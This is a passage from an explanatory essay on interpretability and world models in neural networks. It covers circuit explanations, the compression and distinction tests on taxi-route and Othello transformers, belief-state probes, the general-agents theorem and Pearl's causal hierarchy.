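Méloux and colleagues did this in two ways. First, they looked for circuits, parts of the network that can do the task by themselves. They found 85 that made no errors, and each had on average about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logical operations. Second, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could correspond to each algorithm's intermediate steps. They replaced those neurons' values with values from other inputs and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Across the two algorithms,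 159 different assignments of steps to neurons passed this test perfectly.

Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks.

The first result is weaker than it looks, because the whole network may not rely on a circuit that can do the task alone. The network may also contain several working circuits, so more than one of these explanations could be partly right. The second result is more troubling, since experiments that change a network's activations are supposed to rule out explanations that merely fit its outputs. But XOR has only four inputs, or four clusters of inputs when the researchers added noise. A wrong explanation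 would have many more chances to fail on a task with thousands of inputs. Méloux and colleagues accept that larger models may behave differently, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

One response they discuss is to accept many explanations as long as each is useful for prediction and control. Another is to demand more of an explanation, for example that it account for every part of the network. Choosing the simplest explanation would not have been enough to single one out in their experiments. They also compare the situation to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

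### What counts as a valid explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that each network has one correct explanation, whether or not anyone finds it. This *ur-explanation*, as they call it, describes the computations that the network performs on its learned representations. An explanation is faithful to the extent that the activations it predicts at each layer match the network's own. Matching the outputs is not enough, so the second XOR algorithm would be unfaithful to a network that used the first. Méloux and colleagues' results show that an explanation can pass our tests without being the ur-explanation. They don't show that Ayonrinde and Jaburi are wrong, because a network could have one correct explanation that our tests fail to identify.

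Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how networks compute their outputs, by four properties:

- **Model-level.** It explains the neural network itself, not a larger system that also includes search tools or several models.
- **Ontic.** It refers to real entities, not just to ideas that help people predict the network.
- **Causal-mechanistic.** It traces the causes step by step from input to output, without gaps.
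- **Falsifiable.** Evidence could show that it is wrong.

Nanda and colleagues' account of the adding network fits this definition. By contrast, *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) uses the general method's efficiency to explain why training comes to favour it over memorisation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say this explanation can be seen as non-ontic because efficiency is a hypothesised measure.

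All four properties matter, because faithfulness alone is not enough. An explanation that included the idle circles in the Pizza network could match the activations very well, but only a causal account would reveal that the circles make little difference. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also admit that people's purposes affect how much precision an explanation needs. The cosine formula explains which answers Sager and colleagues' networks give but not the exact scores, so whether it is precise enough depends on which of these we want to explain.

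Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, are more concerned with how researchers reach such explanations. They argue that the field lacks general rules for moving from a finding about a network to a claim about its mechanism. They warn that every result depends on how researchers measured it, and propose five principles:

1. Treat the choice of what to study, such as a neuron or a whole circuit, as a hypothesis.
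2. Distinguish information that is present from information that the network uses.
3. Distinguish showing that a part matters from showing what it does.
4. Work out how the parts depend on each other.
5. Look for what stays the same across networks and conditions, and then reconsider the original choice.

The third principle is easy to neglect. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which temporarily silencing a brain region in zebra finches stopped their singing at once, but permanently destroying it disrupted their singing only for a while. The sudden silencing had disrupted other regions, so the immediate effect did not reveal what the silenced region normally did. In language models, too, later parts sometimes compensate when researchers remove an earlier one. Nanda and colleagues' ablations show only that the five frequencies matter, while the match between the neurons' activations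 and the trigonometric identities shows how the network uses them.

### Does the network explain anything?

So far, the investigators have supplied the explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call networks themselves *proto-explainers*, because the reasons for a network's outputs lie in its internal mechanisms. But by this standard the network that counts moves is also a proto-explainer, although its count explains only the network's reports and nothing about the marker.

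The adding network is a better candidate. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as having learned the principle that modular addition can be treated as rotation around a circle. A teacher could use the same principle to explain to a pupil why 112 + 1 = 0 modulo 113. The network only applies the principle and can't give the right sums if the numbers wrap around at 59 instead, although anyone who understood the principle could work them out.

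King (2026) makes a similar point in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, that a scientific AI system can predict well without forming explanatory hypotheses or designing experiments to test them. He describes an earlier machine of his, Adam, that formed competing hypotheses about yeast genetics, represented them in logic, chose and carried out experiments to decide between them, and revised their probabilities based on the results. If explaining requires weighing alternatives in this way, Adam came much closer to it than the adding network, which has only one way to add and cannot consider another.

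For the same reason, a mechanism extracted from a network is at first only a hypothesis about the target, and scientists have to test it on the target itself before using it as an explanation. Hu and colleagues point out that a network may succeed by a different process from the one that produced its data. For modular addition, a proof can replace this test, because the trigonometric identities guarantee that the method works. There is no such guarantee for a network trained on weather or protein data.

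## Predicting: states, transitions and new cases

We usually test hypotheses by their predictions, and some predictions are harder to get right than others. The easiest test for a network is whether it fits the data it learned from. A harder test is whether it predicts new cases of the same kind, such as examples randomly held out of training. The hardest is whether it predicts kinds of cases that were not in its training data.

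In the row of five cells, the trimmed count passes the first two tests on runs of up to three moves but fails the third on longer runs.

A failure on a new kind of case doesn't count against a model if the case changes the target. For example, if a network that tracks the marker's position fails when a sixth cell is added, that doesn't count against its model, because the row is now different. But a network with a good model of the row should handle a longer run, since the row stays the same.

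### Epicycles

Ptolemy's astronomy is the classic example of accurate prediction from a false structure. In the second century, he placed the Earth near the centre of the universe. In his model, each planet moved on a small circle (the epicycle), whose centre moved around the Earth on a larger circle (the deferent). With further adjustments, the model predicted where the planets would appear in the sky well enough for astronomers to use it for about 1,400 years.

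It worked for a reason. Suppose that Mars and the Earth both move around the Sun in circles, and measure distances in units of the Earth's distance from the Sun. To get from the Earth to Mars, we can go from the Earth to the Sun and then from the Sun to Mars:

(Earth to Mars) = (Sun to Mars) − (Sun to Earth)

The first arrow on the right has length 1.52 and turns once in 687 days, and the second has length 1 and turns once in 365 days. A turning arrow attached to the tip of another is a deferent with an epicycle. The epicycle should therefore be 1/1.52, or 0.66, times the size of the deferent. Ptolemy's figures for Mars, 39.5 for the epicycle and 60 for the deferent, give the same ratio. His epicycle tracked the Earth's motion, although he believed the Earth was stationary.

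The directions of the planets could not reveal the mistake, because many arrangements give the same directions. If we double both circles, Mars still appears in the same place every night. But the structure gets other kinds of prediction wrong. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, mention that Ptolemy's model implied that the Moon came twice as close to the Earth at some times as at others. The Moon should then sometimes look twice as wide, and it never does. Ptolemy also placed Venus always between the Earth and the Sun, where it could never look nearly full, but Galileo saw it nearly full through his telescope in 1610.

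With enough epicycles, or circles on circles, one can trace any smooth repeating path as closely as one likes. An astronomer who adds a circle after every discrepancy will always fit past observations, but we learn nothing about the planets from the fit. Ptolemy's system was better because he fixed the sizes of his circles from a few observations, and they then gave the planets' directions correctly for many others.

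### Maps, orreries and simulators

In his 2024 essay *Language Models, World Models, and Human Model-Building*, the computer scientist Jacob Andreas sorts models into maps, orreries and simulators by the questions we can use them to answer. A map shows a fixed arrangement, so we can use it to find what lies next to what but not what will happen. We can turn the crank of an orrery, a clockwork model of the solar system, to see where the planets will be on any date, but only for the system its maker built. A simulator also lets us set new conditions, so we can ask what would happen if the Sun were heavier or there were another planet.

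Ptolemy's system and Kepler's ellipses are both orreries, though only Kepler's ellipses get the arrangement right. Newton's laws give us a simulator. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used them to calculate where an unseen planet would have to be to cause the observed disturbances in Uranus's orbit, and observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position.

For the row of cells, a map would record that cell 4 is at the end and next to cell 3. An orrery would step through one fixed run of moves. A simulator would take any starting cell and any moves, and perhaps a row of a different length. A network that updates the marker's position correctly for every run is more than an orrery, but it is a simulator only for rows of five cells. The differences between these categories are gradual, so naming the changes a model can handle is more informative than arguing about its category.

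### Same state, same future

The marker's position determines what any later moves will do. Two runs that end in the same cell must therefore have the same future under the same moves, and two runs that end in different cells must differ under some moves. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned these requirements into two tests, which they call compression and distinction. The tests use only a network's behaviour and apply whenever the target is a finite automaton.

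The runs R, R and R, R, R both end in cell 4, but their counts are 4 and 5. A network that trims its counts reports cell 4 after both. If we add the move L, the marker is in cell 3 either way, but the network reports 3 after the shorter run and 4 after the longer one, so it fails the compression test. It also fails the distinction test on R, R and R, R, R, L. These runs end in cells 4 and 3, but both have a count of 4, so the network gives the same reports after them whatever moves follow.

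Vafa and colleagues study networks that generate sequences, so they compare the continuations a network allows rather than the states it outputs. The usual check, whether the network's next move is legal, can miss many failures to tell states apart. If moves off the end of the row are illegal, cells 1, 2 and 3 all allow both L and R, so a network could confuse them and still make legal moves. Telling cell 1 from cell 2 takes two moves, because L, L is legal from cell 2 but runs off the row from cell 1.

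The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages, implies that any two states of an automaton with no redundant states have some continuation that is legal from one and illegal from the other. That continuation may be very long. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random will choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it uses no information about the board.

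They tried the tests on taxi routes in Manhattan. Their street map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. They trained transformers on three types of route: the shortest, the shortest under varying simulated traffic, and random wandering. A continuation counted as allowed if the network gave every turn in it a probability above 1%. The compression score is the share of cases in which the network's continuations after one route were also allowed after another route to the same place. Distinction has two scores. Recall is the share of truly distinguishing continuations that the network identified, and precision is the share of the network's distinctions that were correct.

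| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A linear probe could almost always read the current intersection from the activations of the network trained on random routes, and the network almost never confused two different places. But half the time it allowed different continuations after two routes to the same place, so the continuations it allowed depended on the route taken as well as the current location. When the test covered only the next turn, its compression score was 100%.

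Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that each network's routes implied, adding streets to the real map only when a route required them. The maps contained streets that pointed in impossible directions and passed over other streets. As a control, they added random mistakes to correct routes at the network's error rate. The map from these routes looked much more like Manhattan, so the network's errors were not just random departures from a correct map.

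#### Detours

In the next experiment, there was a 1% chance at each turn that the researchers would replace the network's choice with a random legal turn from which it could still reach the destination. *Quanta Magazine* loosely described this as blocking 1% of the streets. The network trained on shortest routes went from producing valid routes 99% of the time to 69%. With a 10% chance of a detour at each turn, this fell to 8%. The network trained on random routes was much less affected, and still produced valid routes 74% of the time when the chance of a detour was 75%.

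The fall from 99% to 69% implies that a single detour was usually enough to make the network fail. The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 tokens, and with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, only about a third of routes that long would include any detour.

These results may understate how well the networks trained on shortest routes represent the street map. Their training data never included a turn that led away from the destination, so detours are a new kind of case for them, and we would expect them to give such turns a very low probability. When one of them rejects a legal turn, its map may lack the street, or it may have learned that no one drives that way. The network trained on random routes saw many turns away from the destination during training, so its compression score of 0.50 is better evidence of a faulty map.

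Some of that failure came from too little training. Teoh and colleagues trained a standard transformer on the same random routes for six passes through the data instead of one. Its compression score rose to 0.65, and it completed 85% of routes under the heaviest detours. Training the network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn raised the compression score to 0.71 and the completion rate to 95%. But poor compression does not reliably predict failure under detours. A network trained to predict several turns jointly had a compression score of only 0.32 and still completed 87% of the routes.

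#### Othello and seating puzzles

Othello is a two-player board game in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and turn over each other's. Vafa and colleagues tested two existing networks that had learned to continue lists of moves, one from championship games and the other from randomly generated games. The championship network had a compression score of 0.00, and the random-game network had a score of 0.98. When each turn had a 10% chance of a forced move, the championship network completed a legal game 5% of the time and the random-game network 97%. The two networks had performed similarly on existing tests of legal moves and probe accuracy.

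The second network clearly succeeded, which suggests why the first one failed. Expert players visit few of the possible positions, so their games are consistent with many wrong rules. Random games rule out more of them.

The team also gave large language models puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle with enough information for a unique answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible, and its compression score was 0.21. The results show that a model can solve these puzzles without consistently keeping track of their state, though the models date from 2024 and the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

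### Orbits without forces

A network could pass the tests above and still be useless for new tasks. Vafa and colleagues addressed this problem in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by asking what a trained network learns easily. If the network already has a model of some target, it should learn a new function of the target's state from a few examples and extend that function sensibly to other cases.

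Their main example was planetary motion. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. For predictions one step ahead, the transformer's average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planets stayed where they were.

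The researchers then trained the network further to give the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law is

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points. The network's forces at the other points were poor. Next they trained it on the size of the force in about 9,000 other systems, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that its answers followed. In five samples, the program found five different laws, none of them Newton's. One was

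F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁))

and three of the five did not include the distance at all. As a check, the researchers applied the same procedure to a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities. It recovered Newton's law every time.

This is good evidence that the network did not contain Newton's account in a form that it could easily reuse. It does not show that the network was applying five strange laws, because the formula-finding program will produce a formula even for answers that are mostly noise. The test also favoured the comparison method, which was told the masses when the network was not. A small planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so it can't be worked out from the planet's positions. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the network two true values of the force in each test system. The problem doesn't affect their first experiment, in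 which they rescaled the forces so that the masses made no difference, and the network failed there too.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to details of the training. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token instead of giving the network coordinates as numbers, so at the start of training the tokens for neighbouring bins had nothing in common. After training, a linear probe of the token embeddings recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out blurred. A network cannot compute the distance between two bodies without knowing exactly where they are. However, the probe tested only the network's input, and the network's accurate predictions suggest that later layers had better information about position.

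Liu and colleagues also point out that a network which sees a long stretch of an orbit does not need forces. It can fit an ellipse to the points and continue the curve, as Kepler might have. Newton's method needs only the last two positions. If the time step Δt is short, then approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

For example, a planet orbits the Sun in a circle of radius 1. The units are chosen so that GM, the gravitational constant times the Sun's mass, is 1, and the time step is 0.2. If the planet is now at (1, 0), it was at (0.9801, −0.1987) one step earlier, and its acceleration is (−1, 0). The formula gives its next position as (0.9799, 0.1987). The true position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

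Liu and colleagues gave transformers the coordinates as numbers and added noise during training to make the transformers more stable, and they learned to fit ellipses. When the transformers were also restricted to the immediate past, representations of Newtonian forces appeared. Transformers trained only on prediction can therefore acquire either model, and Vafa and colleagues' result does not show otherwise. But Liu and colleagues chose these restrictions knowing that Newton's law depends only on the immediate past, and someone trying to discover an unknown law would not know which restrictions to impose.

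The result also shows that whether a network counts as having a model depends on which model we test for. A network that fits ellipses lacks Newton's model but has a good model of the orbits. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only compare a network with a model the investigator has specified in advance.

#### The board as a basis for new tasks

The same study tested networks trained on Othello. Vafa and colleagues gave each possible board a random label, 0 or 1, taught the network some of the labels, and looked at how it labelled the rest. They measured how consistently it labelled games that reached the same board, and how well it separated games that reached different boards. On both measures, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game had not made the network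 rely more on the board.

The networks were more likely to confuse two boards that allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained networks to draw the board, the drawings often contained mistakes but still implied exactly the right legal moves. We should expect this from a network that learned only to continue games, because it needs only enough information about the board to find a legal move.

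Other results in the study are more favourable. A transformer that had learned Othello correctly identified which player had more discs on the board 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that had not, so it had clearly learned something useful about the board. Random labels are a harsh test because they are unrelated to the features a network might use to organise its positions. Together, the results suggest that a network can follow the board closely while continuing a game, as the network trained on random games did in 2024, yet not use the board as its starting point when it learns something new.

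### Belief states

In all these examples, the sequence of moves determines the state. In many other cases it does not, and a predictor can at best assign probabilities to the possible states. These probabilities make up its *belief state*. "Belief" here means only the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign after seeing the same data.

Suppose that the marker starts in cell 2 and moves left or right at random, and that we cannot see it. At each step, we hear a bump if it pushes against an end, and silence otherwise. We can update our beliefs with Bayes' rule:

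new P(cell j) ∝ Σᵢ old P(cell i) × P(this sound, and a move to j, from cell i)

| Sounds so far | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Chance of a bump next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Silence | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Silence, silence | ¼ | 0 | ½ | 0 | ¼ | ¼ |
| Silence, silence, bump | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |

The first two rows give the same prediction for the next sound, but they are different belief states. At the start, we can be sure of at least two silences, while after one silence we can be sure of only one more. A network that held only the probabilities of the next sound would not be able to tell these states apart.

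The hidden marker is an example of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random among hidden states and emits visible tokens. In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the tokens of such processes. According to *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* was the first paper to show that a linear image of the belief states appears in such a network's activations. With three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle, and for some processes the points that can occur form a fractal. A linear map from the activations to the triangle reproduced the fractal. This shape was known from theory in advance, so the result is much more impressive than finding a pattern and then naming it.

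Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for the same thing in six large language models that had never trained on these processes. They prompted the models with sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of which they had designed. Each language model therefore had to infer both the process and its probable state from the prompt. After several thousand letters the predictions settled, and linear probes of the later activations recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the activations, the probes failed.

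Good predictions alone would not have established this. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, typically predicted about as well as a rule that looks only at the last four letters or so. A comparison with next-letter probabilities was more informative. The belief state contains information beyond these probabilities for some of the processes but not for others, and probes found extra information in the activations only where the theory implied it would exist. Balcells and colleagues also altered the activations, and the results support the same interpretation, although some of their findings were weaker or absent in the smallest model.

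The results are weaker for natural-looking text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a language model trained on such text, which was shaped by a hidden variable with eight states. The best probe reached an R² of 0.49 and identified the true state 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer of the same text.

#### How much the probes show

Like other probes, a probe of belief states may be detecting little more than the tokens themselves. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested this with small transformers trained on processes with four hidden states. Probes recovered the belief states with an R² of 0.78 to 0.93, depending on how much the tokens revealed about the state. But probes of an untrained transformer were almost as accurate, and a probe given only the last four tokens was at least as accurate.

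Training did affect the transitions between states. X sorted the activations into four groups, matched each group to a hidden state, and counted how often the network went from one to another. For processes of medium difficulty, these counts matched the true transition probabilities better in trained networks than in untrained ones. For easy processes there was no clear difference, and for hard ones the method found nothing. The study is small and has a single author, but it uses the right controls, and they show that a high R² is not enough to establish that a representation is a model.

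In theory, too, a transformer may be able to predict very well without a belief state. Teoh and colleagues explain that it can look back at every earlier token whenever it makes a prediction, so training it to predict the next token does not force it to compress the past into a summary. Older recurrent networks must compress the past because they read one token at a time and keep only a summary.

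Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, note that earlier studies of belief states had mostly examined cases like those in the training data. They tested a new kind of case. Their transformers, with only 4,051 parameters each, read groups of three symbols. One symbol was a cause with two possible values, and the other two were effects that each matched it with a fixed probability p. There were three such families, with p equal to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. In one family, the networks never learned to predict the cause after seeing both effects.

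Bayes' rule says how to combine the effects. Each one changes the log-odds of the cause by

λ = log (p / (1 − p))

in the direction of its own value. If p is 0.8, one effect makes its value four times as likely as the other. Two effects that agree make it 16 times as likely, a probability of 94%, and two that disagree cancel out. The networks had learned to add evidence in this way in the other families, and they extended it to the family where they had had no practice. Their errors there were about ten times as large as their overall errors but still far below those of a random baseline. Since the symbols in each family were different, memorised combinations could not have produced this result.

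### Agents that can reach many goals

Experiments can only test the networks that somebody has built. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result about any agent that is good enough at reaching goals. By a world model they mean an estimate of the transition probabilities

P(s′ | s, a)

that is, the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. Someone who knew all these probabilities could simulate the environment.

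The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the probabilities never change. The agent can see the current state and receives a goal. A goal may be a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. Its depth, n, is the largest number of steps in a sequence. For every goal up to that depth, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, where δ is its failure rate. Richens and colleagues then show that the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

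|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

for any n greater than 1.

Suppose that the floor under the row of cells is slippery, so that a push to the right from cell 2 moves the marker only 80% of the time. Suppose also that an agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent on goals of up to 101 steps. The error in the estimate of that 80% is then at most √(0.32 / 90), or about 6 percentage points. For goals of up to 10,001 steps, the limit falls to about 0.6 points. An agent that succeeds only 10% as often as the best possible agent gives the same limit if its goals can be about nine times as long.

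The proof describes how to extract these estimates by giving the agent choices. In outline, we could tell it to push the marker right from cell 2 a hundred times, bringing it back between pushes, and to aim for one of two results: the push works at most k times, or it works more than k times. The agent's first action shows which it has chosen. A good agent will choose the second result if k is 50 and the first if k is 95. Its choice should switch when k is near 80, which gives an estimate of 80%. The procedure doesn't require access to the agent's internals, and Richens and colleagues report that it also worked in experiments where agents fell well short of the theorem's assumptions.

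However, the agent must be able to plan. A second theorem shows that when agents care only about the immediate result of their next action, even perfect choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. Such an agent can choose the better of two actions without knowing how likely either is to succeed.

This result is stronger than the older theorems about regulators. A doorstop or a fixed putter cannot pursue a range of goals, and the extracted model specifies what each action does. Related work reaches a similar conclusion about agents that must adapt when causal relations in their environment change. But the result also requires much more of the agent. No one has shown that current systems are competent across every goal up to a given depth, although the proof needs only a small set of goals, which makes this requirement easier to meet. The agent must also see the full state of its environment,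 which a robot in a house or a language model in a conversation cannot do.

The theorem also does not establish where in the agent the model lies. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, contains the information, but not that any part of the agent holds the probabilities or uses them to plan. An agent that looked up its actions in an enormous table listing the best action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem's conditions. We could extract an accurate model of the row from its choices, but no structure inside it would represent the slipperiness of cell 2. The information would be spread across thousands of entries, and changing one entry would alter only one choice.

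## Responding to intervention: the causal theory

A barometer predicts storms well, but nobody can bring on a storm by moving its needle. Suppose that air pressure is low on 30% of days, that storms follow on 90% of low-pressure days and 5% of other days, and that the barometer always shows the pressure correctly. Whenever the barometer reads low, the pressure is low, so

P(storm | reading low) = 0.90

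Now suppose that someone opens the case and pushes the needle to "low", whatever the weather. The reading no longer tells us anything about the pressure, so a storm is as likely as on any other day:

P(storm | do(reading low)) = 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.305

The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses the symbol *do* to distinguish giving a variable a value from observing that it has that value.

A network that stores only the first number, 0.90, will forecast storms very well as long as nobody touches the barometer. If its input includes the fact that someone has pushed the needle to "low", it will still give a storm a 90% chance, so it fails the fourth condition if that condition is about the target. It could still pass if the condition is about the network itself, because an experimenter might change the stored 0.90 to 0.20 and find that the forecasts change to match. The number would then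 be a cause of the forecasts, even though it does not represent what causes storms.

### What counts as an intervention

According to James Woodward, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. His view that explanations answer what-if questions rests on the same idea. But his definition of causation works only if "intervention" excludes misleading manipulations. In 1993, Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed that A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. Yet a free agent's manipulations can also mislead us. Suppose a lighthouse keeper freely chooses to push the barometer needle to "low" whenever he notices that the pressure has dropped. Storms will follow 90% of his pushes, even though the pushes don't cause them.

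In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, Woodward sets out four requirements for an intervention I on X with respect to Y:

1. I is the only cause of X. While someone holds the needle, it must not also respond to the pressure.
2. I does not cause Y by a route that bypasses X. A drug trial can break this rule, because the act of treating patients may help them recover even if the drug does nothing.
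3. Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X. The lighthouse keeper breaks this rule, because the low pressure prompts his pushes and also causes the storms.
4. I leaves the other causes of Y unchanged, except those on the path from I through X to Y.

None of these requirements mentions people. If dirt jams the needle at random, that is an intervention too.

A cause can also have effects that cancel out. Suppose that X affects Y both directly and through Z:

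Z = 2X

Y = 3Z − 6X

Changing X alone never changes Y, because the two routes cancel. Woodward therefore distinguishes a total cause from a direct cause. To test for a direct cause, we hold every other variable fixed with separate interventions. If we hold Z fixed and raise X by 1, Y falls by 6, so X is a direct cause of Y but not a total cause. Geneticists use the same method when a backup gene takes over from one they have switched off, keeping the backup inactive while they vary the main gene. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) applies the definition of a direct cause to parts of neural networks, where later parts can similarly compensate for the loss of earlier ones.

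### Structural equations

Pearl represents a causal system as a set of structural equations. Each gives one variable as a function of its direct causes and an error term, which stands for everything the model leaves out. For the barometer, the equations are

reading = pressure

storm = f(pressure, chance)

The variable on the left is always the effect. To work out what happens if someone pushes the needle to "low", we replace the first equation with "reading = low" and keep the second. The chance of a storm doesn't change, because the reading doesn't appear in the second equation.

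Two sets of equations can fit the same observations and still disagree about interventions. Consider

Y = 2X + U

Z = X + 3Y + V

where U and V are error terms. If we substitute the first equation into the second, we get

Z = 7X + W, where W = 3U + V

We could therefore describe the data equally well with the first equation and this new one. But the original pair implies that raising Y by 1 from outside raises Z by 3, while the new pair implies that it leaves Z unchanged. Under the new pair, the remaining correlation between Y and Z would have to come from unmeasured factors, because U now affects both.

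Replacing one equation while keeping the rest assumes *modularity*, meaning that we can disrupt each mechanism without disrupting the others. *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (Woodward, 1997) connects intervention with a related idea, *invariance*. A relation is invariant if it holds under some range of interventions. The relation between a barometer's reading and storms stops holding when someone pushes the needle. The relation between a spring's length and the weight on it holds under many changes of weight, though not under one that overstretches the spring. Invariance is therefore a matter of degree, and a relation can be causal without being a universal law.

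Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, denies that all causal systems are modular. If each effect has a cause of its own, we can set each effect independently of the others, but she thinks this situation is special and probably rare. A network that uses the same weights to compute two quantities is probably not modular, because changing the weights to alter one computation would alter the other. Experimenters can avoid this problem by overwriting an activation instead, which replaces the equation for that activation and leaves the other equations as they were. But the quantity of interest may involve many activations, which may also carry other quantities.

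### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels:

| Level | Question about the weather | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | How likely is a storm if the barometer reads low? | 0.90 |
| Intervention | How likely is a storm if someone pushes the needle to "low"? | 0.305 |
| Counterfactual | The pressure was low and there was a storm. How likely would a storm have been if the pressure had been high? | Between 0 and 0.056 |

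We cannot give a single answer to the third question, even if we know the results of every possible experiment on the pressure. Suppose that setting it low always gives a 90% chance of a storm and setting it high always gives 5%. One hypothesis is that 5% of days would have a storm at either pressure, 85% only at low pressure, and 10% at neither. Another is that 5% would have a storm only at high pressure, 90% only at low pressure, and 5% at neither. Both predict the same experimental results. But if there was a storm on a low-pressure day, the chance that high pressure would also have brought one is 5/90, or 5.6%, on the first hypothesis and zero on the second.

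The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that Pearl had not justified separating the second level from the third, since a claim about an intervention is already a claim about what would happen. *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) reports Pearl's reply that observational data and a causal graph, which shows what affects what, can be enough to answer second-level questions, while third-level questions typically require the equations themselves. The two hypotheses about storms illustrate his point because they share a graph and all their experimental probabilities.

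### Learning from passive data

Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) holds that we can answer questions at one level only with information from that level or a higher one. Suppose a weather machine shows "low" at random on 30% of days and causes a storm on 90% of them. Storms occur on 5% of the other days. Its records of readings and storms would look just like the barometer's, but pushing its needle to "low" would raise the chance of a storm to 90%. A system that saw only these records could not tell the two devices apart, however many days the records covered.

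In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) prove that observational data are almost never enough to answer every question about interventions. Answering the rest requires assumptions beyond those needed to study associations, as Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) also stress in *Causal Inference*.

With suitable assumptions, passive data can be enough to predict the effect of an intervention. Suppose that the barometer is wrong on a random 10% of days, and that we also have accurate records of the pressure. A storm now follows 72.5% of low readings. But whatever the barometer reads, storms occur on 90% of low-pressure days and 5% of high-pressure days. The philosopher David Papineau would say that the pressure screens off the reading from the storm, since the two are no longer correlated once we take the pressure into account.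 If moving the needle does not change the pressure, we can combine these figures to get the probability of a storm after we move it, 0.305, without touching the barometer.

That last assumption is essential because we would see the same pattern if the needle controlled the pressure and the pressure caused storms. To rule this out, we need further information, such as a record that the pressure always falls before the needle does.

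A learner can also watch interventions without making any. If a child sometimes pushes a barometer's needle at random, and the records show when, the learner can count how often storms follow the pushes.

This weakens a common argument about language models. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) claims that any system trained only on observational data, including nearly every current language model, is provably restricted to the first level. On this view, a model's apparent causal reasoning only reflects regularities in its training data. But those data include descriptions of interventions and their results. A model might read that researchers pushed a needle to "low" on 200 days and that 61 storms followed. Although the model would only have observed a sentence, that sentence contains the second number. The theorem does not rule this out, because it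 concerns records of readings and storms, not reports of experiments on them. The paper also accepts that extra causal knowledge can take a system beyond the first level.

Reports can be wrong or incomplete, and a model that can repeat the results of famous experiments may not be able to work out what a new one would show. We therefore have to test it on interventions that its training text does not describe.

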